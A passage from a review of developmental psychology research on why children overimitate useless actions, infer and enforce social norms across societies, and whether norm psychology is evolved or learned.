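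In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) try to combine the causal and social explanations. They propose that children copy quickly and without much thought when an action resembles one that normally does something, such as pressing a button on a box. Children consider whether they like the demonstrator or want to follow a rule only after they start to deliberate, which happens when an action plainly has no connection with the goal or when they learn of another solution. On this account, children should at first copy even someone they dislike.

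To test this, the researchers had 61 German children, aged about five and a half, colour pictures with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it away, and the third comforted the victim with a new sheet. Then either the aggressor or the helper took a marble out of a transparent box after performing four useless actions: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a rod on the palm and pressing a button. The child then had a turn alone. Next, the other adult took out a marble without the useless actions, and the child had another turn alone. Another 28 children got the box with no demonstration.

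Children copied an average of 1.61 useless actions from the aggressor and 2.14 from the helper, compared with 0.60 among children who had seen no demonstration. The difference between aggressor and helper was not significant. After the efficient demonstration, the averages fell to 0.97 for children who had first watched the aggressor and 1.21 for those who had first watched the helper. Only the helper group's average was still significantly higher than that of children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl take this as support for their account: children copied both adults at first, then stayed loyal only to the helper.

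The data support the first half of that claim better than the second. Children clearly copied an adult who had just been cruel to someone, even with nobody watching, which counts against the view that they copy mainly people they want to be like. But the gap between the groups was larger before the children knew the shorter way (0.53 actions) than after (0.24), the opposite of what the account predicts. The researchers acknowledge that a direct test found no significant difference in how the groups changed. One group remained significantly above the comparison level and the other did not, but this is not evidence that the two groups differed from each other.

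The distinction between actions on the box and actions away from it is also less clear than it seems. Schleihauf and Hoehl estimate that children performed actions on the box 56 percent of the time and actions away from it 10 percent of the time, but many children pushed the lever without having seen anyone do it.

| Useless action | No demonstration | After the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|
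| Pressing the button | 11% | 74% |
| Pushing the lever | 50% | 57% |
| Tapping the rod on the palm | 0% | 38% |
| Clapping | 0% | 16% |

*Share of children who performed each action, calculated from Schleihauf and Hoehl's counts. The right-hand column combines children who watched the aggressor and children who watched the helper.*

The demonstration greatly increased button-pressing, as expected if children quickly copy plausible actions. But it made almost no difference to lever use, and it led more than a third of children to tap the rod on their palm, which could not have released a marble. Fast copying followed by deliberation is still a reasonable way to reconcile the conflicting results, but this experiment is only weak evidence that children's minds work that way.

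Schleihauf and Hoehl also point out that affection may not explain the remaining copying. A child who keeps performing the helper's useless actions may want to be like the helper. But the child may also think that someone who behaves well knows the proper way to open the box, and that someone who tears up other people's pictures doesn't know the proper way or care about it.

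## The explanation that children take useless actions for norms

Some developmental psychologists think that much of overimitation comes from children's belief that there is a proper way to do a task, such as opening a box. According to this normative account, a child who sees someone deliberately do something pointless infers "this is how it is done" and copies the action to do the task correctly.

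Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, compare the useless action to kicking the ball in football. Carrying the ball over the line would be easier, but it would not count as a goal, so spectators don't conclude that players who kick it misunderstand how balls move. Similarly, a child can know that tapping the lid does nothing to the door and still think that tapping is part of the activity. If so, Keupp and her co-authors argue, "overimitation" is a misnomer, because the child has copied nothing superfluous.

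Children would also copy a useless tap if they misunderstood the mechanism or wanted to please the adult, but each explanation predicts a different reaction to someone who leaves the tap out. A child who taps to please the adult has no particular reason to care whether anyone else taps. A child who thinks the tap releases the toy might warn someone who forgets it, but should lose interest once that person has got the toy out without tapping. A child who thinks tapping is the rule should still object then, because the person did it wrong.

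### What children say about the useless action

In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds directly about the actions. Most of the children did not say the useless action was necessary for reaching the goal, although most did say this about a comparable action that was necessary. When asked why each action was done, most could explain what the necessary one achieved, but they were unsure what the useless one was for.

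These answers count against the theory that children automatically encode every deliberate action as a cause. The same children had no trouble talking about the action that worked, which weakens the possible reply that they hold causal beliefs they cannot put into words.

The researchers also tested four-year-olds, who performed the useless action when they were pursuing the goal it had led up to, not every time they used the apparatus. They usually skipped it if an adult had already done it for them. A child who wanted to resemble the adult would still have had a reason to do it, but a child who thought it had to be done once before opening the box would not, whether they saw it as a rule or as part of how the box worked.

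Kenward and his co-authors concluded that children do not know the purpose of the useless action and learn a norm that they should do it. Their results support the first claim more directly than the second. Someone following a recipe may rest the dough for an hour without knowing why, either because they think this is the proper way to make bread or because they suspect the bread will be worse otherwise. If asked what the resting is for, they could naturally answer "I don't know" in either case.

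### Objecting when a puppet leaves the action out

Researchers have tested whether children think the useless action is binding on others by letting them watch someone omit it. In Kenward's (2012) *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, 48 children aged 3 and 5 watched an adult demonstrate several tasks alongside a puppet. In one task, the adult knocked on a toy jewel before putting it back. When the puppet took its turn and left out the useless action, most of the children protested, and some used words like "should" or "must". They protested even after the puppet had reached the goal, when the action was plainly unnecessary.

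Keupp and her co-authors developed this method further. They gave 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds three games, each with a useless part that was physically separate from the rest. In one game, an adult turned the hand of a clock on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell.

With some children, the adult emphasised the method. She first showed them that the apparatus could ring a bell, then said she would show them something else, announced "now I'm going to dax", and performed the whole sequence twice. With the others, she emphasised the goal. She did not show them the bell beforehand, and announced only that she was going to ring the bells. She then invited the child to have a go and turned away, pretending to write.

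Next, a puppet had two tries. It turned the clock hand on one try and skipped that step on the other, and the bell rang both times. After each try, the adult asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly. Finally, the child had another try with the puppet present.

Every child copied the useless action in at least one game on their first turn. All but one did so on their second, after seeing the puppet succeed without it. The wording made no significant difference to how much they copied. They copied less the second time, so a few may have doubted that the action mattered, although the puppet's presence could also have affected them.

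Children protested on 29 percent of the turns in which the puppet left out the useless action, and hardly ever when the puppet included it. In 84 percent of the clear protests, they used explicitly normative language, such as "you must do it like this". About half the children protested at least once, so those who protested did so in fewer than two of the three games on average.

Protest was more common when the adult had emphasised the method, but the difference was small, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation. The figure was about 6 percent when the researchers counted only protests made after the bell had rung, which a mistaken belief about causes cannot easily explain.

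The children's answers to the adult's question depended more on age. A child who guessed would have a 25 percent chance of calling the puppet wrong when it left out the action and right when it included it. Five-year-olds gave this pair of answers more often than chance with either wording, and more often when the adult had emphasised the method. Three-year-olds did not do so reliably with either wording, and mostly said the puppet had been correct both times. Keupp and her co-authors suspect the question was too verbal for them, since children of that age often protest against mistakes they fail to identify when asked.

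These results are hard to explain by confusion about causes. When Lyons and his co-authors put a gap between the two halves of an object, children mostly stopped copying the useless action, but in Keupp's study they kept copying it despite a gap. The instructions may explain the difference. Lyons had told children to do only what they had to, whereas Keupp's experimenter invited them to join in a game.

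Wanting to be like the adult does not easily explain the protests either. It could explain them only if children also thought that everyone else ought to be like the adult, and that belief would itself be a norm.

### Inferring a norm from a single action

In Keupp's experiment, the adult strongly hinted to some children that there was a correct method, by inventing a name for it. But children also objected to the puppet when the adult had talked only about ringing the bells. Keupp and her co-authors call this "promiscuous normativity", a readiness to see norms where there may be none.

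Other experiments gave children fewer hints. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, showed children new actions without saying how they should be done. They varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching the child and whether the action seemed to be one that people already knew. They concluded that children need very little evidence to infer a norm, mainly that an adult acts deliberately and seems to be doing something familiar to competent members of the culture.

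In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult perform an action once, even though nothing in the adult's words or behaviour suggested there was one. When someone else acted differently, the children objected. Schmidt and his co-authors describe this as going from "is" to "ought", because the children concluded from one person's action that everyone should act that way.

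If three-year-olds routinely infer a norm from one deliberate action, the normative account could explain why visitors at Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who taught them nothing and then walked away. A child who makes this inference can think there is a right way to open a box without being taught or watched. The 2016 result does not show that the zoo visitors inferred a norm, and nobody asked them about the rod, but it does show that the lack of instruction is not an objection to the normative account.

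Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that children can infer a norm without being taught it, but hold to it more strongly when an adult has deliberately shown them the action. Children under three seem less ready to infer norms unprompted and may need more explicit guidance. This age difference fits the rise in overimitation during the preschool years, although many other abilities also improve at that age.

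Children do not apply every norm to everyone. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds objected to moral violations, such as destroying someone's property, whoever committed them, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group. This is a sensible way to treat a convention, since a French driver who keeps to the right in France is not breaking a British rule. It also suggests that Schmidt and colleagues overstated the case in their report of the 2016 experiment when they wrote that children see the norms they infer as applying to everyone equally. Children may apply those norms only to people they count as part of their own group.

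### What protest can and cannot reveal

All this evidence depends on taking protest as a sign that a child has a norm in mind. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children's protest* that protest alone is not enough to show this. They discuss experiments in which an adult teaches a child a game with an invented name, and a puppet then announces that it will play the game but does something else. They suggest that the child might instead object because the puppet has disobeyed an adult, because it seems unable to follow the rule and needs help, or because it has said one thing and done another.

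The children in Keupp's experiment may have protested partly because the adult had shown them what to do, so a puppet that did otherwise seemed disobedient. They may also have thought it was their job to correct the puppet, because during a warm-up it had deliberately made mistakes, such as trying to fit a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, partly to encourage them to step in. However, they hardly ever corrected the puppet for including the useless action, so they were not simply finding fault with everything it did.

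The mismatch between words and actions is a more serious problem, because it could explain why the adult's wording affected protest. When the adult had emphasised the method, the puppet said it was going to dax, then left out half of what the child had learned to call daxing. When the adult had emphasised the goal, the puppet said it was going to ring the bells, and it did. A child who cared only about whether the puppet did what it said would protest more in the first case. But some children also protested in the second, which the mismatch would not explain.

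Brandl and his co-authors also point out that "norm" can mean too many things. A person who goes out in the rain without an umbrella has made a mistake but hasn't broken a social rule. In Kenward's 2012 experiment, children objected significantly more when the puppet did something irrational, such as polishing a jewel with a black marker instead of a cloth, than when it left out the useless knock. They also objected more to the irrational acts than to the puppet breaking a convention by sorting jewels into the wrong colours. So children protest against foolishness at least as readily as against breaches of convention, and we can't tell from a protest about the missing knock which of the two they are objecting to.

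Kenward argued that children can learn that an action ought to be done without knowing what kind of "ought" it is. They may leave open whether the knock is good manners or good technique. This claim is weaker than saying that children take the action for a convention, and it fits the evidence better. It also fits the uncertainty of the five-year-olds in the 2011 study, who did not know what the useless action was for.

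Children may also learn to protest by watching others do it. *From imitation to implementation* describes an experiment with 120 children aged 2 and 3. Some saw an adult demonstrate an action, and others also saw an adult enforce it when somebody did it differently. The children who had seen the enforcement protested more against the same breach. Only the three-year-olds also enforced a new action.

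Protest therefore depends partly on whether a child has learned that people speak up about such things. A child who thinks the puppet is wrong may still say nothing, so the half of Keupp's children who never protested may have included many who silently disapproved. A low rate of protest in a community would be equally ambiguous, which matters for later studies of how children in eight societies correct one another.

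When experimenters let preschoolers make up a way to play with some objects, the children later objected to newcomers who played differently. It made little difference whether they had made up the game together or alone. Because the children had invented the game, they could not have been enforcing a convention they had observed in their community. They seem to have thought that once there is a way to play a game, others should play it that way. This supports the idea that young children see norms almost everywhere, but it also makes their protests weak evidence of what their culture has taught them.

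### Whether a norm makes children copy

Even if the protests express a belief about norms, that belief might not be why children copy. A child could copy the clock-turning out of habit or to please the adult, then conclude from having done it that it must be part of the game. In that case, the protest would result from the copying. Watching the adult closely could also lead to both the copying and the protest. To show that the belief causes the copying, researchers have to strengthen the belief and see whether copying increases.

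In 2013, Keupp and her co-authors varied the adult's emphasis, expecting it to affect copying as well as protest. Emphasising the method made children more likely to judge leaving out the useless action a mistake, but they copied no more than the other children. Almost all the children were already copying, so there was little room for an increase. A fairer test needs a task on which children sometimes leave the useless action out.

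Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016) gave children a task in which a useless action sometimes destroyed a valuable item that belonged to someone else. Children often copied the action when it was harmless. When it destroyed the item, they copied it significantly less and were less critical of others who left it out. But they copied even the destructive action more when the experimenters presented the activity as a convention than when they presented it as a means to an end.

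This is better evidence that normative beliefs affect copying, because copying was no longer close to its maximum. It also improves on the sliding dowel experiment described earlier, in which the useless tapping only took up San and Australian children's time, whereas here the useless action itself did the damage. The children's leniency towards others is particularly informative, because if they had refrained only for fear of getting into trouble, they could still have insisted that the other player follow the rule. They seem instead to have thought that the rule did not apply when following it would harm somebody.

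Keupp and others had also found in 2015 that children copied less when the context differed from that of the demonstration. People likewise follow most conventions only in certain contexts, such as waiting for the host to start eating at a dinner party but not waiting for anyone when eating a sandwich at a desk.

Cristine Legare, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has studied this question by varying the apparent purpose of a demonstration. UT Austin's *Selective Imitation Shows Children are Flexible Social Learners, Study Finds* describes an experiment she published with Wen, Herrmann and Whitehouse in 2015. Children aged 4 to 6 watched a video of an adult performing a series of arbitrary actions with a box and some geometric objects. In one version, the objects ended up where they had started, so the actions achieved nothing. In the other, the adult used the last object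 to open the box and then put that object inside. Children who saw the version without a result copied the actions more closely, while those who saw the box opened were more inventive with the objects.

Legare and her co-authors take this to mean that children treat actions without a practical result as conventions, which a good group member should perform exactly. But children who see no result have only the method to copy, while those who see the box opened can choose to copy the method or the result. This difference could lead children to copy more closely when they see no result, even if they aren't thinking about conventions.

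A second study makes it less likely that the simpler explanation is sufficient. Children noticed departures from the original actions more accurately when those actions were conventional than when they were practical, so they had paid more attention to the details or thought the details mattered more.

Several other cues seem to prompt the same interpretation. Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013) tested how copying depended on the number of people who performed an action and on what they said about it, using eight combinations of demonstration and wording with 259 children aged 3 to 6. *Parents scaffold flexible imitation during early childhood* lists the cues that research has identified: the objects end up where they started, several people do the same thing, they do it at the same time, or an adult describes it as a custom. An ordinary puzzle-box demonstration has few of these cues,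 because one adult usually performs it alone and it ends with a prize. If children also interpret that demonstration as a convention, they do so with little prompting.

The cross-cultural evidence on this point is limited but supportive. Researchers had studied this flexibility outside the West only with practical tasks until Clegg and Legare tested children in Vanuatu and the United States for *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Children's Imitative Flexibility*. Children in both countries copied conventional tasks more closely than practical ones, so the distinction does not depend on Western schooling or parenting.

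The normative account could also explain why children in Vanuatu copied practical tasks more closely than American children did, if children in Vanuatu more readily assume that practical tasks, too, have a right way to be done. But the difference in copying cannot be the only evidence for that assumption. Researchers would need to show the same children a puppet taking a shortcut and see whether those in Vanuatu objected more.

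### Normative wording at home and in the laboratory

A more recent experiment, by Bach and Pauen, complicates this explanation. They asked 160 German children aged 4 and 5 to get a cookie out of a transparent jar by unscrewing the lid. Each child first watched an adult open the jar and also do something that had no function. Half the children watched an unfamiliar experimenter in a laboratory, and half watched their own caregiver at home. In each setting, some adults used normative wording, along the lines of "this is how it should be done", and others did not.

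Overall, neither the wording nor the setting significantly affected how much children copied. Normative wording increased copying in the laboratory but had no effect at home. If children copied useless actions because they took them for norms, telling them there was a norm should have increased copying in both places, unless they had already assumed there was one.

Children may have been too familiar with such jars to believe their caregiver. A four-year-old has probably seen a parent open hundreds of jars without any extra steps, so doing it oddly once, with a solemn announcement, might seem like a joke. In the laboratory, the child did not know how the experimenter usually opened jars and had to rely on what she said. On this reading, children still copy because of norms, but they weigh the announcement against what they already know about the people and objects involved.

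A less favourable reading is that children in a laboratory take "this is how it should be done" as an instruction from the experimenter. They comply because they want to do well at whatever the stranger is testing, a concern they don't have at home. If so, much of the effect of normative wording in other laboratory studies could also be compliance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings because the setting and the demonstrator changed together. Having caregivers demonstrate in the laboratory and experimenters demonstrate at home would help to separate them.

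Either way, the result limits how far laboratory findings apply to ordinary life. Children learn most of their table manners from familiar people in familiar rooms, where the wording had no effect. However, the evidence is limited because Bach and Pauen tested a single demonstration with one cookie jar, while parents repeat their instructions at every meal.

### Overimitators as teachers

If overimitation comes from a tendency to see norms, children who overimitate should differ from other children in how they learn and teach conventions. Stengelin, Schleihauf and colleagues (2022), in *Spreading the game*, tested this with five-year-olds in a German city. They first gave 149 children two tasks. In one, an adult tapped the locks of a transparent box before lifting off the cover to get a sticker. In the other, she pressed a light switch before unzipping a transparent bag. The researchers then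 selected 32 children who had copied the useless action on both tasks and 32 who had copied it on neither.

These children then watched a video in which an adult explained a game that nobody could win or lose. In one game, the player used a blue stick to push a wheel around a marked path, said "Pit" when passing a wooden block, swapped the blue stick for a red one, and went round again. The children could play with the objects however they liked. Afterwards, they recorded a video to teach the game to a child in another kindergarten.

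About 100 days later on average, each child watched a video of a different game, recorded by a child from the same group, either overimitators or the others. The children didn't know they had been matched this way. Each child then played the game and recorded a video, as before. The researchers expected the overimitators to preserve the games better, and the gap between the groups to widen as the games passed from one child to the next.

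| Measure | Overimitators compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Following the rules when playing | No significant difference |
| Passing on the rules in a video | No significant difference |
| Normative language when teaching | More |
| Changing the game learned from an adult | Less |
| Changing the game learned from a child | No significant difference |

*Main results from Stengelin, Schleihauf and colleagues.*

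The games did deteriorate. On a scale of 0 to 11 for how closely they matched the adult's original version, children averaged 7.77 after watching the adult and 6.67 after watching another child. But the games deteriorated about equally in both groups, so this study does not support the idea that overimitators are especially good at preserving conventions.

The overimitators said more things like "one must do it like this" when they explained the game, although they did not talk significantly more overall. Stengelin and his co-authors suggest that a tendency to see actions as normative may explain both their language and their copying. The normative language cannot have caused the overimitation, because the researchers measured overimitation before the children had seen the games. But a third factor, such as a wish to sound like a competent adult, could have caused both.

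One detail in the paper is hard to reconcile with this result. The German instructions typically used the pronoun *man* ("one"), which often marks a rule, and the researchers counted it as normative language when children used it. They report that 12 of the children who had not overimitated used *man* after watching the adult, compared with 5 of the overimitators. In the later round, 8 children used it, none of them overimitators. The overimitators may have expressed rules in other ways often enough to reverse the overall comparison, or the paper may have swapped the two groups in that passage. Until someone settles this, the finding about language is weaker than its statistics suggest.

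Stengelin and his co-authors offer a reason why the groups followed the rules equally well. A puzzle box gives children a choice between copying the method and going straight for the sticker. The games had no sticker, so they offered no such short cut. Children who skip the tapping on a box may therefore be just as willing as overimitators to learn a convention when it is plainly a convention. The two may differ only in whether they think a convention applies to a box with a sticker in it.

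## How children enforce conventions in different societies

Until recently, researchers had studied how children enforce conventions only in middle-class families in Europe and North America. The children who objected when a puppet left out a useless action came from such families, so they may have protested partly because their parents explain rules and encourage them to speak up. If people everywhere readily infer norms from what others do, children raised very differently should also correct someone who gets a convention wrong.

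*Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how 376 children aged 5 to 8 in eight societies enforce conventions. Three groups lived in the cities of La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India. The five rural groups were the Hai||om of Namibia, who lived by hunting and gathering until recently; the Wichí of Argentina, whose ancestors gave up that life more than a century ago; Quechua farmers in Bolivia; and Kikuyu farmers and Samburu herders in Kenya.

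### A sorting game with two rules

The children learned to sort 16 wooden blocks, each red or blue and round or square, onto two upright sticks. Half learned to sort by colour and half by shape. They learned from a video in which a man speaking their own language used phrases such as "This is how you play this game", and then practised with another child.

On another day, each child watched a player who had learned the same rule. The researchers then changed the pairs so that one child watched a player who had learned the other rule, but neither child knew this. Suppose Asha had learned to sort by colour and Ravi by shape. If Ravi put a red square on a blue square, he would be following his own rule, but it would look like a mistake to Asha.

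The researchers counted every intervention by the observers, including saying "no", pointing, shaking their head and moving a block. Observers intervened about 3.6 times as often when the rules conflicted as when they matched. They intervened more often when the rules conflicted in all eight societies, though the difference was less certain in Leipzig than elsewhere.

Kanngiesser and her co-authors found that the Hai||om children intervened most and the Leipzig children least, while the other six groups were similar. Children in larger communities intervened slightly less often, but the data are also compatible with no relationship. The researchers had expected city children to intervene more than rural children, because earlier studies had found that people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfairness. They thought the Hai||om children might not intervene at all, since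 hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian and to tolerate disobedience in children.

The researchers suggest that the game resembled Hai||om children's ordinary play, which is often rough and mostly unsupervised. For the Leipzig children, they cite a survey in which German adults were less likely than Indian or Argentinian adults to think people should confront a rule-breaker, and more likely to favour gossip or doing nothing. So a Leipzig child who stayed quiet may have disapproved as much as a Hai||om child who took the block away.

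In the 2020 comparison of overimitation, German children copied useless actions more persistently than Hai||om children. In the enforcement study, Hai||om children were much keener to enforce conventions. The studies involved different children and tasks, but the contrast suggests that a low rate of overimitation in a community doesn't mean its children care little about conventions. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that children copy useless actions mainly because they are quick to see norms, unless Hai||om children are less likely to see a norm in the way someone opens a box.

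### Orders, reasons and gestures

How children intervened also varied. In all five rural groups, observers gave orders such as "don't do it" much more often than they mentioned a rule, while city children did both about equally. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected city children to mention rules more often, as children had in earlier experiments with puppets. The researchers suggest that children may have assumed another child already knew the rule.

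Gestures and actions on the blocks were each about 30 times as common as physical contact with the player. Hai||om children relied more on such non-verbal methods than on words. The mix of methods varied by society, but not by whether the society was rural or urban.

Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. Their observers had intervened 22.3 times on average, compared with 8.8 times in the other pairs. Persistence probably helped, although some observers may have kept going because they saw the player wavering.

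Every child in the experiment met the matching rule first, so some may have grown bolder by the time the rules conflicted. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because earlier studies found the same difference when separate groups of children faced each situation. Head teachers gave consent at the five rural sites, which suggests that the children there went to school. Berl and Hewlett's objection to the San studies, that schooling may have made the groups more alike, could also apply here.

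The children had also been told that there was a way to play, so the experiment shows only that children in all eight societies enforce a convention they have been taught. They might not infer one from watching a stranger tap a box.

Children also gave up nothing by enforcing the conventions. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) reports on 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies who could punish selfishness towards someone else. They began to do so in middle childhood. Kanngiesser and her co-authors note that children had to give something up to punish, and say that this punishment became reliable by the age of 9 or 10 in four of the six societies. Children seem to correct others for some years before they will make a sacrifice to do it.

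### Giving up a preference for a norm

A child who corrects others for breaking a convention may still ignore it when it is inconvenient. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) tested whether children would follow a norm when they wanted something else. They invited 104 American children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party at Duke University. An adult gave each child a blue sticker like the ones the adults wore and told them, "We are Duke!"

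The child first said which plate, cup, tea and snack they felt like using. Before taking each item, the child watched what seemed to be a live video call, in which a woman or a six-year-old girl chose one of the less appealing options, such as vegetables instead of a doughnut. For two of the items, she presented the choice as a norm: "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack." For the other two, she said she felt like using that item for her own tea party that day.

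Children switched from their own choice to the speaker's on 28 percent of norm trials and about 19 percent of preference trials. They followed norms, but not preferences, more often than chance would predict. If they had only wanted to get on with the speaker, her preferences should have influenced them too. The scoring worked slightly against the hypothesis, because children got no credit when the speaker endorsed the item they had already chosen, which happened on 13 norm trials but only 8 preference trials.

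Li and colleagues used a six-year-old girl as one of the speakers to check whether children were simply deferring to adults. Norms influenced children more than preferences did, whether the speaker was the girl or the woman. Children followed the woman somewhat more often than the girl. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of adult authority.

The effect was modest. Even when the speaker stated a norm, children adopted the speaker's choice only just over a quarter of the time. The wording also differed in several ways at once, so "we", "always" or the mention of Duke could have made the difference. When a puppet later departed from the speaker's choices, children protested only 6 percent of the time, which suggests that children this age don't always enforce the conventions they follow.

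### How sharing comes to follow local norms

Following a norm about sharing can require a child to give something up, and breaking one can leave someone else worse off, whereas sorting blocks the wrong way harms nobody. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues studied sharing norms among 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies, including Berlin, Phoenix, Pune, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania.

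Each participant chose either to keep two rewards or to keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of about their own age. Before choosing, they watched a video in which a local adult commented on the options. All the adult participants and some of the children heard that both options were fine. In six of the societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, or the reverse.

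In Phoenix, 54 percent of adults shared, compared with 20 percent of Shuar adults and 20 percent of Hadza adults. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was the more correct choice. They were also more likely to share if other people in their society thought so, whatever their own opinion.

From about the age of 8, children became more likely to share in societies where adults shared more, though the relationship was statistically reliable only from about 10. Younger children's choices did not follow this pattern. Older children in Pune and on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, still shared less than the adults there. Adults in both places were divided about which choice was right, which may have left children without a clear norm to follow.

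Compared with the neutral message, hearing in a video that sharing was right multiplied children's odds of sharing by about 4.4, and hearing that it was wrong cut them to a little over a third. A child with a 50 percent chance of sharing after the neutral message would have an 81 percent chance after hearing that sharing was right and a 26 percent chance after hearing that it was wrong.

House and colleagues concluded that children's responsiveness to norms develops similarly across societies and leads them towards different local behaviour. The evidence for this similarity is weaker than their title suggests. A statistical model in which responsiveness developed identically everywhere predicted the data better than one in which its development varied between societies, but the gap was only slightly larger than its standard error. Children responded reliably to norms by age 4 in Berlin and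 Phoenix, but only from about 6 or 7 elsewhere. House and colleagues suggest that young children in those two cities may simply have been doing what they thought adults wanted.

Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) later found similar divergence across several kinds of cooperation when they compared fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*. According to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*, they had more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities play games involving sweets, and asked children and adults what the right choice was.

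Younger children in all five societies mostly did what got them the most sweets. From about age 8, their choices moved towards local norms, especially on fairness and trust. In some places they became more willing to turn down an unfair advantage or to share with a stranger. Shuar children instead focused on avoiding waste, which people in their communities considered right. Counting only how often children shared might have made the Shuar children seem slow to learn norms, because the norm they were learning was about waste.

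Children and adults in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. Children often knew they should be honest before they consistently were, so a child's behaviour can be a poor guide to which norms the child has learned.

Some children may match the adults around them before middle childhood. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* describes a sharing game with 179 children aged 3 to 18 in the Philippines. The only strong predictor of how much they shared was how cooperative the adults in their camp were, and age made little difference. All the camps were Agta, so a child's immediate neighbours may matter as much as the wider culture. However, children and adults in a camp also face the same conditions, which might lead them to share similar amounts without any norm.

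### The case for an evolved norm psychology

Researchers broadly agree that children in all these societies respond to norms, and that what the norms require and how children enforce them depend on where the children grow up. They disagree about whether children are born with mental abilities specifically for norms or develop them from more general abilities as they learn from other people.

Chudek and Henrich (2011), in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, argue that humans evolved a norm psychology, a set of dispositions for detecting, remembering, following and enforcing a community's standards. They extend the case for faithful copying as an adaptation. Once our ancestors depended on skills too complex for anyone to invent alone, those who learned well from others had an advantage. As people came to depend on each other too, they also benefited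 from doing what everyone else did, such as using the same warning signal for a snake.

Sanctions then changed whether it was worthwhile to follow a norm. Following a norm is worthwhile when *qS* > *k*, where *k* is the loss from following it, *q* is the chance of a sanction for breaking it, and *S* is the loss from that sanction. In an invented example, a village expects every household to paint its door blue each spring, which takes a day. If a household doesn't, there is a three-in-four chance that its neighbours will refuse to help with its harvest, which would add four days of work. Leaving the door unpainted therefore saves one day of work but adds three on average.

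Chudek and Henrich point out that sanctions can sustain almost any behaviour, including some that harms the whole group. A child born into a village where people enforce a rule about blue doors does best to learn the rule quickly, without first asking whether it does anyone any good. They argue that, over many generations, this favoured genes that made people look for norms, feel shame at breaking them and dislike others who broke them. Competition between groups then spread the norms that helped groups to succeed, which would explain why so many norms encourage cooperation.

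Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke who worked on both the sorting game and the tea party, leans toward the same view. In their report on the sorting game, he and his colleagues call the enforcement of conventions a human universal that emerges early, and in the tea-party paper they suggest that the motive to act conventionally may be an adaptation. But he also thinks social interaction plays a large part in development. He has argued that children inherit a tendency to see others as acting intentionally, and that their ability to imitate develops from this tendency through contact with people.

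### The case for a learned norm psychology

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks culture supplies much more than the content of norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that young children follow and enforce norms through general processes found in many animals. A toddler who hands over a toy and gets a hug becomes more likely to do it again, just as a toddler who reaches for a toy and gets it becomes more likely to reach again. Familiar events are pleasant and unexpected ones are unpleasant, so a child who sees a puppet do something in a new way feels uncomfortable and tries to restore the old way. On this account, children at first say "No!" and "must" just because they have found that these words make people stop.

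Children start only later to think about what others expect and what the rules allow. Heyes argues that they learn to think this way from other people, mainly through conversation, much as they learn to read. She calls such abilities "cognitive gadgets", mental skills that children acquire from their culture and that improved over generations because groups with better versions passed them on. In her view, children genetically inherit a better memory, a stronger interest in faces and voices and a greater liking for social approval, none of which is specific to norms.

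Heyes also disputes the usual evidence for the evolved view. All societies may have norms because they faced similar problems and reached similar solutions. The importance of norms does not show that they evolved, since reading is also important and is far too recent to have evolved. Early development would be good evidence only if children understood norms before they had a chance to learn them, and most children hear plenty about sharing and hitting before they are three.

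Children and adults tend to confuse what is common with what is right. After hearing that a group usually listens to one kind of music, for instance, children disapprove of a member who listens to another. Heyes also objects that a mechanism designed for norms ought to distinguish common behavior from right behavior. This objection is less convincing because, in Chudek and Henrich's account, people first evolved to notice and adopt whatever was common in their community, so their account would predict some confusion.

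Critics of Heyes usually object that if norms have mattered for so long, natural selection should have favoured children who needed less and less experience to learn how norms work. Heyes answers with research on fear. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, but once they are paying attention, they seem to learn to fear either in the same way. Selection may likewise have directed children's attention towards other people without building a special mechanism for norms. The fear research shows that her account is possible, but it can't establish how children learn norms.

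Other critics accept part of Heyes's account. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, agrees that culture shapes explicit reasoning about norms but doubts that the underlying processes are as simple as she suggests. The philosopher Kim Sterelny questions whether people have a distinctive way of thinking about norms, since they may apply ordinary reasoning to a distinctive subject. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes concedes that he may be right.

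### Evidence from infancy and unusual upbringings

The two views differ most clearly over children who have had little experience and those who have had unusual experience.

| Case | Evolved norm psychology | Learned norm psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns | May or may not imitate, since evolved abilities can appear later | Cannot yet imitate |
| Toddlers | Infer norms before experience could have taught them to | Follow and enforce whatever is familiar or rewarded |
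| Children who have been rewarded for doing the opposite of an adult | Still object to departures from the adult's way | Object when someone does copy the adult |
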